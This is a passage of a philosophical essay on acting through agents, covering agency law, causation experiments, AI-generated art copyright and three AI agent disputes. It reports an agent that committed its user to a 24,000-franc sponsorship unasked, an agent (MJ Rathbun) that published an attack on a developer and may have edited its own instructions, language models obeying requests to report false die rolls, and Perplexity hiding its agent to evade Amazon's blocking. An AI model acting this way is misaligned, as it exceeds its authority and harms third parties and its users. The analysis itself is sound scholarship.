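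Finally, suppose Ben gets £8,400 by telling the buyer that the car has done 40,000 miles, when he knows it has done 90,000. Ann did not lie, because lying requires an intention to say something false and she had none. The lie belongs on Ben's tree, as part of how he got the price, but on Ann's tree it can only be one of the circumstances in which her authorisation led to a sale.

It is more natural to say that Ann sold her car and Ben deceived the buyer in selling it for her than to say that the sale was not hers. She did not authorise Ben's way of persuading the buyer, but he signed the kind of contract she asked for. The sale for £7,500 was different because it broke her limit on price. If she had told Ben to give the false figure, she would have deceived the buyer through him, and if he had also believed the figure, she would have been the only liar.

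| Description | £8,400, honestly | £7,500 | £8,400, with the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann sold her car | True, intentional | False, unless £8,000 was only a target | True, intentional |
| Ann sold it for at least £8,000 | True, intentional | False | True, intentional |
| Ann sold it for £8,400 | True, but she did not choose the figure | False | True, but she did not choose the figure |
| Ann lied to the buyer | False | False | False |
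| The contract binds Ann | Yes | Only if she led the buyer to think Ben could set the price, or ratifies it | Yes, but the buyer can usually cancel it |

A change of mind complicates the account. Garcia-Godinez imagines a company that withdraws its spokesperson's permission to talk about prices. If she reveals them before hearing of the change, he thinks the company can argue that she acted outside her amended authority. Suppose Ann sends a message on Wednesday raising the minimum to £8,500, and Ben sells for £8,400 on Thursday without having seen it. On Garcia-Godinez's reasoning, Ben exceeded his power while obeying every instruction he had received. American agency law generally avoids this result by treating a withdrawal of authority as effective only once the agent has notice of it. This rule also gives the better account of who acted. Ann had instructed Ben to sell on terms that allowed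 £8,400 and had not yet stopped him, so she sold her car, though for less than she wanted by then.

### Contracts, chauffeurs and a sculpture

In contract law, the amount of discretion hardly matters. As long as Ben stays within his authority, the contract binds Ann as firmly as if she had chosen the buyer and price herself. It may bind her even at £7,500 if she gave the buyer reason to think Ben was free to set the price. Lawyers call this apparent authority.

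A principal who gives an agent discretion can still be liable for the agent's fraud. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a firm of solicitors let a clerk handle clients' property without supervision, and he tricked a widow into signing her property over to him. The House of Lords held the firm liable, although only the clerk had deceived her and the firm had neither known about the fraud nor gained from it.

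Discretion matters much more when a worker carelessly injures someone. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' carelessness does not normally extend to customers who hire an independent contractor. Courts traditionally distinguished employees from contractors by asking who controlled how the work was done. An English judge said in 1880 that a servant is subject to his master's command "as to the manner in which he shall do his work". A chauffeur's employer can tell him which road to take and how fast to drive, while a taxi passenger only names the destination. If each driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the chauffeur's employer is liable and the taxi passenger is not.

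The control test is not good evidence for the critic, because it determines who should pay, not whose act the driving was. Neither the employer nor the passenger hit the cyclist. The test is also an unreliable way to decide who should pay. Hospital managers cannot tell a surgeon how to operate, yet in the twentieth century English courts began to hold hospitals liable for the carelessness of the surgeons they employed. Courts now consider control along with other facts, such as who provides the tools and who bears the financial risk.

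The United States Supreme Court used a list of this kind to decide who authored a sculpture in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989). A group that campaigned for homeless people had the idea of a modern Nativity scene, with a homeless family on a steam grate, and hired the sculptor James Earl Reid to make the figures. Reid proposed putting the family's belongings in suitcases or shopping bags, but the group insisted on a shopping cart. Both sides later claimed the copyright. American law treats an employer as the author of what an employee creates as part of the job, so the group argued that Reid had been its employee.

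The court unanimously held that Reid had not made the sculpture as an employee. He was a skilled worker who used his own tools in his own studio, and he decided when to work and whom to hire as assistants. The group's control over the details of the sculpture was not enough to make him an employee. Anscombe's director might fail the same test, since the director specifies the building and leaves the bricklaying to the bricklayers. The court left open whether the group might be a joint author of the sculpture.

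### Prompts and pictures

People who make images with AI systems are in a position somewhat like the group's. A user types a description of a picture, known as a prompt, and the system produces the picture. In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, the United States Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give the user enough control to be the picture's author.

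The Office's reasoning depends on a distinction between ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the particular way someone expresses them. A prompt for a cat in a dressing gown reading a newspaper leaves open the cat's face, the folds in the gown and the light in the room. The system fills these in, and can do so differently each time a user enters the same prompt. The Office did not think that revising a prompt many times gives the user more control over how the system makes the picture. It compared this to rolling dice repeatedly, because the user only gets more pictures to choose from. Jason Allen said he had entered at least 624 prompts for a prize-winning image. The Office had refused to register it in 2023 because he would not exclude from his claim the parts the system had generated.

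Users can still own what they contribute. The Office said that copyright can cover a user's own drawing if it remains visible in the result, changes the user makes afterwards, and the creative arrangement of generated material. The day after the report came out, the Office registered a picture on the basis of such an arrangement.

Later rulings have not settled how far prompting a system can make someone the author of its output. In March 2025 a federal appeals court decided *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which Stephen Thaler had named his computer system as the sole author of an image. The court held that an author must be human, and did not need to decide how much a human must contribute when using such a system. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Beijing Internet Court had taken a more generous view in November 2023. It held that a man was the author of a portrait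 he had made by choosing and adjusting his prompts and settings, because the picture reflected his own choices and judgement.

The Copyright Office's rule is the critic's best example, but that is because copyright protects the details of a picture. A person who leaves the details open leaves open what makes someone an author in this sense. Selling a car is different, because a sale consists in giving up ownership for money, and Ann does that whatever the price. How much discretion matters therefore depends on whether the act consists in settling the details. If it does, a person who leaves them open leaves the act to someone else.

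### Orders with almost nothing in them

We can test this by making the director's orders less and less specific. Suppose she first gives the builders full drawings, then asks only for a hospital with 40 beds, then for "something useful for the town", and finally hands over the money and asks them to spend it well. Each time, they build the same hospital. If she gave them drawings or asked for 40 beds, she could describe it as a hospital without seeing it. If she asked for "something useful", she could say only that the town has something useful, and it would be misleading to say that she built a hospital, since building one was the builders' idea. If she asked only that they spend the money well, she did little more than pay for a hospital.

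A person can exercise a legal power through an agent even when the instructions leave much more to the agent's discretion. Suppose Ann signs a general power of attorney that lets Ben manage all her property, and then leaves on a long voyage. Ben sells her car and buys a small boat in her name. Ann has never thought about boats, yet she now owns one, and she owes the price if Ben has not paid it. It is natural to say that she has bought a boat through Ben. Her link to the boat is the power she gave him. She intentionally had Ben manage her property, although she did not intentionally buy a boat. Ludwig uses the general power of attorney as a model for spokespeople who may also make policy, and who can therefore commit a principal to something the principal never intended.

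When the principal is a group, even the principal's plan need not be in any individual's mind. Ludwig describes a chess club that will meet at the library if it is central, open at a convenient time and well equipped. The members vote on each condition separately. A third reject only the location, another third only the time, and the rest only the facilities. Each condition passes by two to one, so the club accepts all three, although every member thinks that one of them fails. The club's spokesperson then announces that the library meets all the club's requirements, which no member believes. The announcement is still the club's, and Ludwig counts it as sincere, because the members have committed to acting on the result of the votes.

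An instruction can also be too open-ended to authorise anything. Suppose Ann gives Ben her car keys and says only, "Surprise me." If he paints the car green, Ann has not painted it, since she had no plan about paint and no rule attributes his act to her. If he sells the car, she has not sold it either. A general power of attorney is broad, but it covers certain kinds of act, whereas neither Ben nor a buyer could learn from "Surprise me" that he may transfer anything she owns.

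## Dice rolls and chains of command: experiments on acting through others

Psychologists can test claims about what most people would say of a heroin supplier, or of a client who hires an assassin. They have also measured how people feel when they give or follow orders, and how honest people are when a machine reports for them.

### The cigarette and the petrol

Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of how people use the word "cause". In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. As the flames are dying, a second man, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré thought the second man's act replaces the first man's as the cause. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, people would trace the fire back to the cigarette.

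*Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains* (McClure, Hilton and Sutton, 2007) reports four experiments that tested examples of this kind. According to the legal scholar Andrew Summers in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (2018), participants gave more causal weight to a person who fanned the flames than to the wind, and more to a person who started the fire than to lightning. Summers concludes that Hart and Honoré's principle about free choices has good empirical support.

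The experiments also suggest a reason for the preference. It depended on how far participants thought people could bring such a cause under social control, and generally not on how much the cause raised the probability of the fire. If this is why people pick out human acts, they have the same reason to pick out a client who hires an assassin, since the law can deter clients as well as assassins.

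Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, found good evidence for Hart and Honoré's view that a voluntary act is the goal of a search for causes. In chains of physical events, people tended to choose the most recent cause. But if the chain began with a human action, they traced the result back through the later physical event to that action. The study did not test whether a voluntary act is also a barrier to tracing a result further back, because nobody in these chains made a choice after the first person had acted.

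Hart and Honoré's requirement that the later act be informed also has some support. Four experiments in *Acting knowingly* (Hilton, McClure and Moir, 2016) described a physical event that gave someone an opportunity to produce a result. Participants judged the person's act to be more of a cause if they were told the person knew about the opportunity. Knowledge made the act seem more deliberate but no more voluntary, which suggests that people treat these as separate features, as Hart and Honoré did.

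### The tourist, the nut and the businessman

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, studied chains of events that began with anything from an animal or a thing to a deliberate manipulator. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 online participants in the United States.

All the experiments used versions of the same six stories. In one story, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops a nut, which lands in a cup of coffee. A businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and Cedric, who is sitting across from him, falls backwards, hits his head and dies. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "The tourist caused Cedric's death" on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point.

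The table gives the average ratings for causing the death in versions where the second person meant to kill. It uses the Manhattan story as an example, but the figures cover all six stories. The rows come from four experiments, so comparing them means comparing different groups of people.

| What starts the chain | Rating for the first factor | Rating for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| A pigeon drops a nut by accident | 3.07 | 6.03 |
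| A tourist drops a nut and foresees that the businessman will jump up | 4.05 | 6.07 |
| A tourist drops a nut to fluster the businessman | 4.95 | 5.70 |
| The same, but the tourist also foresees the death | 5.30 | 5.63 |
| A tourist drops a nut to get Cedric killed | 6.08 | 5.23 |
| A tourist drops in a drug that makes the businessman want to kill | 6.52 | 4.57 |

Participants did not deny that the first factor caused the death in any of the first five rows, as they would have if a deliberate act were a complete barrier. They came closest to denying it for the pigeon. The pigeon's rating was 4.69 when a startled dog knocked the table over and 3.07 when the businessman knocked it over in order to kill. But when the tourist had planned the death, the businessman's intention made little difference. The tourist's rating was 6.08 if the businessman meant to kill Cedric and 6.21 if he only foresaw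 the death.

Participants in that experiment also tended to agree that the tourist caused the businessman to jump up. Their average rating was 5.45 when the businessman meant to kill. In *Kennedy*, Lord Bingham had said that nobody causes another adult's voluntary and informed act.

Participants were more inclined to agree than to disagree that the businessman exercised free will, which weakens one possible defence of Hart and Honoré, that he was not free because he was escaping hot coffee. A better defence is that the questions allowed participants to call both men causes, whereas Hart and Honoré were interested in which one we would call *the* cause. The ratings therefore count against the view that a free choice removes an earlier person from the causes, but not against the view that it affects whom we single out as the cause.

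The results for the drug support Hart and Honoré more clearly. In the experiment that compared it with the nut, the drug lowered ratings of the businessman's free will from 5.23 to 2.78 and ratings of him as the cause of the death from 5.66 to 4.57. He was judged less of a cause when his act did not come from his own deliberation, as Hart and Honoré's requirement of a free choice implies.

Murray and Lombrozo explain the whole pattern by how firmly the result depends on each person. Someone who intends a result will try another way if the first fails, so the result depends more on that person and less on everyone else. They infer that a mob boss who hires a hitman loses some control over the killing because the hitman might disobey, though a skilled hitman may give him more control.

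### A hired attacker

In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) asked about a principal who gives instructions, unlike the tourist, who never tells the businessman to do anything. Their story loosely follows an English case, *R v Rook*. A man contacts a hired attacker online, meets him, and gives him specific instructions for attacking a woman and making it look like an accident. The attacker injures her in her home and she dies.

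In the first study, 90 people in the United Kingdom rated both men on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Instigator | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | 75.0 | 89.9 |
| Blame | 83.4 | 91.0 |
| Deserved punishment | 79.9 | 87.7 |

The attacker scored higher than the instigator on each measure, but participants clearly did not think that his choice absolved the instigator. They were also asked to divide 100 points between the two men. When the researchers converted the free ratings into shares and averaged the two formats, the instigator received 41.6% of the causal responsibility.

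The original story did not make clear whether the instigator wanted the woman dead. A study with 136 people varied this. When he told the attacker to kill her, participants rated his causal responsibility at 88.9 and the attacker's at 91.8, which was not a significant difference. When he only told the attacker to "rough up" the woman, the ratings were 80.3 and 95.4. Whether the attacker meant to kill did not significantly affect how participants compared the two men. Many ratings were near the top of the scale, which may have hidden smaller differences.

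In another study, 99 people read that the woman either died from the attack or survived with a damaged leg and later died when the injury made her fall downstairs. Participants gave both men less causal responsibility when she died from the fall, and their ratings of the two men no longer differed significantly, but both averages stayed above 75.

Cheung and colleagues think these results are consistent with a legal rule under which a voluntary act breaks the causal chain only if the earlier person could not reasonably have foreseen it. That rule is closer to Feinberg's view than to that of Hart and Honoré, who thought a free act could become the cause even if it was entirely predictable. But the results do not contradict Hart and Honoré's rule, because it does not apply to people acting in concert, as the instigator and the attacker were. The results are harder to reconcile with Glanville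 Williams's wider claim that urging an adult to do something does not cause the act, at least if we read it as describing what ordinary people think.

### How it feels to give the order

If the principal and the intermediary both bear responsibility, we might expect both to feel that they are acting, a feeling psychologists call the sense of agency. People may report what they think they ought to feel, so researchers often measure it indirectly. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People give shorter estimates when they move voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes them move, so researchers treat a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

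*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested 36 women in groups of three. The women took turns as commander, operator and victim. On each of 60 trials, the operator pressed one of two keys, and a tone followed after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds. One key also gave the victim a painful electric shock on the hand. In one condition the operator chose the key while the commander watched, and in the other the commander told her which one to press. The operator earned €0.05 for each shock, and the commander earned the same for each shock she ordered.

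| Average estimate of the delay | Operator decides | Commander decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 437 ms | 487 ms |
| Commander | 475 ms | 477 ms |

Operators gave longer estimates when they followed orders, so they seem to have lost some of their sense of agency. Commanders' estimates were almost the same whether they gave the orders or just watched, so they did not gain the sense of agency that operators lost.

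The women's ratings of their own responsibility were different, averaging 89% as free operators, 41% as operators under orders, and 81.5% as commanders who gave orders. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders may have known they should feel responsible and said they did without actually feeling it. This is possible, but people can also correctly judge that they are responsible for something without having any particular feeling about it.

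Commanders and operators were also hard to compare in the first experiment, because commanders spoke while operators pressed keys, and both estimated the delay after the operator's key press. In a second experiment, with 33 women, commanders sent their orders by pressing a key and estimated the delay from their own key press. Operators again felt much less responsible under orders. On average, they rated their responsibility at 37% when the order matched the commander's choice and 83% when they were free to decide.

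Giving orders did not consistently make people harsher. In the first experiment, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than they chose to give as operators (29.2). In the second, they ordered fewer as commanders (31.3) than they chose to give as operators (36.3).

Chains of command often include people who pass on other people's orders, like the East German minister who turned the council's decisions into orders for the army. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) compared people who decided whether to order a shock with people who passed on the experimenter's decision. A human carried out the order in both cases, and in a third condition participants gave their own orders to a robot. The researchers recruited 48 people and got usable time estimates from 28. They found no difference in the sense of agency between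 those who decided and those who passed on orders, whether a human or a robot pressed the final key.

Thirteen of the 48 participants said they had deliberately disobeyed on some trials, ten of them by refusing to pass on orders for shocks.

In a separate brain-scanning study, the same researchers analysed responses from 23 people who watched the victim's hand. Brain areas linked with empathy responded no differently when participants had decided on the shock than when they had passed on an order for it. Some of these areas had responded more strongly in an earlier study, in which participants chose to deliver the shocks themselves, but the two studies tested separate groups. With only 23 people, the researchers would probably have detected a difference between commanding and relaying only if it was large.

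The sense of agency is a poor guide to who performed an act. If authorship depended on it, a shock that one woman ordered and another delivered would have no full author, even though one of them deliberately pressed the key. A principal does not need the feeling either, since Anscombe's director can be building a hospital while she plays cards.

### Ten rolls of a die

The shock experiments gave operators almost no discretion, since each order specified a key. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues varied how much a principal had to specify and measured how often people cheated. Each participant watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and received one US cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while someone who reported a six every time earned 60.

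In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple computer program report for them. The table shows the percentage in each group who reported honestly or gave the program honest instructions.

| Condition | What the participant did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
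| Rules | Told the program which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of sample reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study gave 801 people almost the same task, but those in the delegation conditions could choose to report for themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty was very similar to that in the first study. The first study is better evidence that the form of the instructions makes a difference, because nobody in it chose whether to delegate.

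Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that most people do not like to think of themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes rules has to enter an instruction such as "if the roll is 1, report 6", which is plainly an instruction to lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the program determine which numbers to change. The researchers had not expected the rules to reduce honesty as well, so the explanation fits the vaguer instructions better than it fits delegation in general.

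The scoring may have exaggerated the difference. The dial had seven settings, and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so a participant who stopped one setting short of it counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported, so the scoring alone does not explain the effect.

The dial setting fixed only the total of the reported rolls. The program picked rolls at random and changed them until they added up to that total, so a participant who chose "maximize profit" never had to think about reporting the fourth roll, a 1, as a 6. But anyone who understood the task knew that earning more than 35 cents required false reports. Although her instruction was vaguer than a set of dishonest rules, she still intentionally had the program overstate her rolls for money, just as she would have by writing those rules.

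This differs from Ben's lie about the mileage of Ann's car, because he could have done what she asked without lying. The dial is more like the Sanders interview, where vagueness made the details easy to disown. The experiment suggests that principals may also use vagueness to avoid admitting to themselves what they are asking for.

### Asking a person and asking a machine to cheat

People usually give instructions in words, whether to an assistant or to an AI system. In another study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the same task, both for a human and for a large language model, an AI system that responds to ordinary text. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

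People and models differed in how often they followed the instructions. The researchers passed the instructions on to 975 people, who earned more if they followed them. When the instructions called for reporting the highest number every time, many people reported honestly instead. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are not a guide to how current ones behave.

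A similar experiment taxed participants' earnings and gave the tax to the Red Cross. Here principals did ask machines to cheat slightly more, wanting a machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average and a human to declare 85.0%. Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the end of the principal's instructions reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did.

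Under Roxin's theory, which bases authorship on control, a principal is more clearly the author of the false reports if she can count on obedience. Going by the figures, she would then be more clearly the author when she uses one of these models than when she asks a person. But if a person agrees to cheat for her, she has given the same instruction and received the same false report, and the chance that someone else would have refused does not seem to change what she did.

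### From a questionnaire to an act

In the studies of judgement, participants answered questions about who caused the death, who was responsible and who deserved blame or punishment, but none about who killed the victim. They could give a client and an assassin almost equal ratings on all of these and still deny, without contradiction, that the client killed anyone.

Asking people this question would be useful, because the meaning of "kill" depends on how people use the word. If nearly all English speakers denied that the client killed her rival, it would be hard to argue that she did in the ordinary sense. But their answers would not explain how her contribution differs from that of a king who commissions a palace.

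Attitudes matter more for acts that depend on rules, such as Perino's announcement, but only the attitudes of people who take part in the practice count. Outsiders' answers to a survey could not affect whether her reading was an announcement.

Experiments can also show what a principal knew and intended, which determines what she did intentionally. Köbis and colleagues showed a separate group the three sets of training examples and asked how the program would behave after training on each. For every set, the most common prediction was correct. Most participants who chose the set with only sixes therefore probably knew what the program would do and meant it to report false numbers for them.

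## Three AI agents: a purchase, a sponsorship deal and a published attack

The programs in the die-roll experiments could only report numbers. AI agents can now log in to accounts, negotiate with strangers and publish articles, sometimes while their users are asleep. Three of them have caused disputes since late 2025. One shopped in an online store that wanted to keep it out, one agreed to an expensive sponsorship, and one published an attack on a software developer. The shopping agent had the least to decide for itself, and the agent that published the attack had the most.

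### Shopping on Amazon

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Comet logs in to a user's Amazon account, views products and initiates purchases. Suppose a user types, "Buy me a phone charger for under $20." The Assistant chooses the charger, the seller and the delivery method, and pays $17 from her account. The user has intentionally bought a charger for less than $20. She has also bought it for $17, though she did not choose that price, just as Ann sold her car for £8,400.

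Amazon objects to the Assistant entering its store, not to somebody else buying the charger. Before Comet's release, it had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed there, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity decided not to have Comet send a signal that an agent was at work. Such a signal would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the courts had to decide who accesses Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops there.

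The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Circuit Judge Milan Smith (2026) describes how each company interpreted this process. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details, and argued that software has no intent apart from the user's directions. Amazon answered that the Assistant acts autonomously and, in Perplexity's own words, "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon attributed the Assistant's actions to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers direct it. Neither company argued that the Assistant itself accessed the store.

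In March 2026 a federal district judge, Maxine Chesney, found strong evidence that Perplexity had used Comet to access customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) says that, under the ruling, an agent's access may be unlawful once a website has prohibited it, even if the user has agreed. The judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, suspended the ban during the appeal and lifted it on 4 August. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again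 Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). None of these rulings is a final judgment.

The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the federal law concerns access by a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but the court held that this does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's computers. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime. They limited their decision to the word "access" and the evidence before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways for the Assistant's actions.

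This describes well what the user does, since she can enter the store with the Assistant much as she could with an ordinary browser. But it is little help in deciding whether an AI agent can act. The federal definition of "whoever" includes companies, so being a person under the statute is a matter of legal status.

The court's reasoning is also less convincing for the Californian law, which covers causing a computer to be accessed as well as accessing it. Even if the user accesses the store, Perplexity may be one of the causes of that access, because its servers send the Assistant instructions for navigating the site. The statute in *Kennedy* similarly distinguished administering a drug from causing someone to take it.

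Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon had also begun to block Muse, an agent from Meta. Muse's users saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". If the user is the one who accesses the store, she may also break that agreement by sending an agent. Goldman would call this simple generation, like breaking a promise by coming home late. The view that protected Perplexity from the hacking claim could therefore mean that its customers are breaking their contracts with Amazon.

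### A sponsorship at Davos

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

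The agent chose whom to approach, what to propose and what to accept. Heyneman intentionally sought a place at Davos through the agent. He also approached the businessman through it, although the agent had chosen the man, because his request included approaching people.

Heyneman did not intentionally agree to pay 24,000 francs. It is less clear whether he agreed unintentionally, as an owner can sell a painting at auction for a sum she never considered. But the owner has authorised a sale, whereas Heyneman had asked for a speaking slot, not a sponsorship. It is as if Ann had asked Ben to find out how much her car might sell for, and Ben had sold it.

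If Heyneman had given the agent his company's card and told it to buy whatever would get him onto a stage, it would be natural to say that he had bought a sponsorship through it, even if the price shocked him. His later actions do not make the actual deal his. He refused to pay for the sponsorship, so he did not ratify it, and paying to attend was a separate act that he performed himself.

### An attack on a software developer

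Scott Shambaugh helps to maintain matplotlib, software for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent's account, MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent then searched Shambaugh's earlier contributions and published an attack on its blog, accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness.

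The agent's operator, the person who ran it, later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, by Shambaugh, reproduces the operator's account. The main instruction was to "act as an autonomous scientific coder" by finding bugs in scientific software, fixing them and submitting the fixes. The operator also told the agent to blog often about its work and its dealings with other programmers. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it was published.

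The agent chose the project, the bug, its reply to the rejection, the evidence against Shambaugh and the decision to publish. It ran on OpenClaw, a program that stores a description of the agent's personality in a text file. The file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Call things out", but also "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had first appeared. The agent may therefore have acted on an instruction that it wrote, whereas a border guard could adopt a rule of his own but could not write it into his superiors' orders.

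Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, partly because its code submission, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The table shows what we can say the person behind the account did under each explanation.

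| Description | Agent wrote it unprompted (75%) | Operator directed or approved it (20%) | A person posed as an agent (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran an agent that fixed code and blogged | True, intentional | True, intentional | False |
| Published the post | Arguably true, unintentional | True, intentional | True, intentional |
| Attacked Shambaugh | False | True, intentional | True, intentional |

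The answer in the middle row depends on what counts as publishing. A newspaper owner publishes articles she has never read, so the operator may have published the post simply by running the blog. But attacking someone's reputation requires intending to target that person, and under the most likely explanation, the operator had no such intention.

In an earlier post, Shambaugh argued that it makes little difference whether a human prompted the attack, because either way one person can now use agents to harass thousands of people without being traced. He is right about the danger, but what the operator did depends largely on what the operator intended. The operator's later conduct also matters. The agent stayed active for six days after the attack, and the operator's only reported correction was "you should act more professional". Once the operator knew about the post and could remove it, leaving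 it online was the operator's own choice, regardless of who wrote it.

### The agent as a tool

Perplexity's argument suggests the general view that an AI agent is a tool and whatever it does is its user's act. This view fits the charger purchase well, because the user wanted a charger, the Assistant got it for her, and we can explain the purchase without mentioning anyone else. It also stops users from escaping responsibility by blaming software, just as a person who copied a confidential letter can't escape it by blaming the photocopier.

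The tool view works less well for Davos. A person can use a tool and produce something she did not want, as when a driver presses the accelerator and hits a wall. But a person can agree to pay someone, in the ordinary sense, only by meaning to. If the agent was just a tool, Heyneman used it to produce a message worded as an agreement, and nobody had agreed to anything, although the businessman had good reason to think that somebody had. The tool view can explain why Heyneman should bear the cost, but it does not imply that he agreed.

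The user wanted the agent to deal with people on his behalf, but that does not mean he intended every method it used. A supporter could reply that his general intention is enough. On that reasoning, the operator of MJ Rathbun, who also wanted that agent to deal with people, would have intentionally attacked a man whose name the operator may not have known.

### The agent as a proxy

A second view treats the agent as something like an authorised human proxy. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) defend what they call the principle of delegation, that a user who is entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent that acts for her. The agent needs no entitlement of its own because the user is exercising hers through it.

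Amazon can answer that the user's entitlement depends on its conditions, which forbid unauthorised agents. Its spokeswoman compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Some entitlements do not transfer. A gym member, for example, cannot send a friend to use the equipment in her place. Pattison and colleagues can accept this, because they defend only a strong presumption in favour of access and allow platforms to restrict agents that cause concrete harm. Their principle is about what platforms should permit, and it does not settle whether a user buys something when her agent orders it from a store that has forbidden the agent. She presumably does, just as a customer who brings a dog into a shop that bans dogs still buys the bread she pays for.

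The proxy view gives a clearer account of Davos than the tool view, because a proxy has a scope. Seeking a speaking slot was within the agent's scope and committing Heyneman to a large payment was not, so he sought the slot through the agent but did not commit to the payment through it. Likewise, submitting a bug fix was clearly within MJ Rathbun's scope, so the operator submitted code to matplotlib through the agent. It is less clear whether the attack was within its scope, because the instruction "you respond, dont ask me" gives wide permission without specifying what kind of response is acceptable.

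Critics of the proxy view can object that a proxy has to accept the role, as a spokesperson does on Ludwig's account. Yao denies that current AI systems have normative commitments or form intentions to act together with someone. If Yao is right, an AI agent can send a message such as "I'll take care of it", but it cannot commit itself to doing anything. A human proxy who breaks her word can also lose her job or face a lawsuit, and it is hard to say what an AI agent would lose.

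A supporter could reply that to accept a role, it is enough to behave as someone who had accepted it would, by keeping to the limits, asking when in doubt and stopping when told. Capable agents often do these things. But such behaviour is only evidence that a person has accepted a role, since Ben could follow Ann's instructions to the letter as a joke, without ever agreeing to act for her. Whether this difference matters for an AI agent depends on whether its acceptance involves anything more than its behaviour, and philosophers disagree about that.

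For many acts, it makes no difference whether the agent has accepted its role. A shop sells a drink when a customer puts money into its vending machine, although the machine has not agreed to act for the shop. The shop set the machine up to sell, and under a rule what happens at the machine counts as a sale by the shop. The purchase of the charger could likewise count as the user's, even if the Assistant is not a proxy in Ludwig's sense. A person's acceptance explains why she owes her principal loyalty and care, and why the principal can blame her for failing, but the principal does not always need it to act through her or through something else.

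Acceptance matters more when the agent goes beyond its instructions. On Garcia-Godinez's account, a proxy who exceeds her power becomes the author of what she does. If Heyneman's human assistant had bought the sponsorship without permission, we could say that the assistant had agreed to it. If an AI agent cannot be a proxy, it may not be able to become the author either.

### Acts without an author

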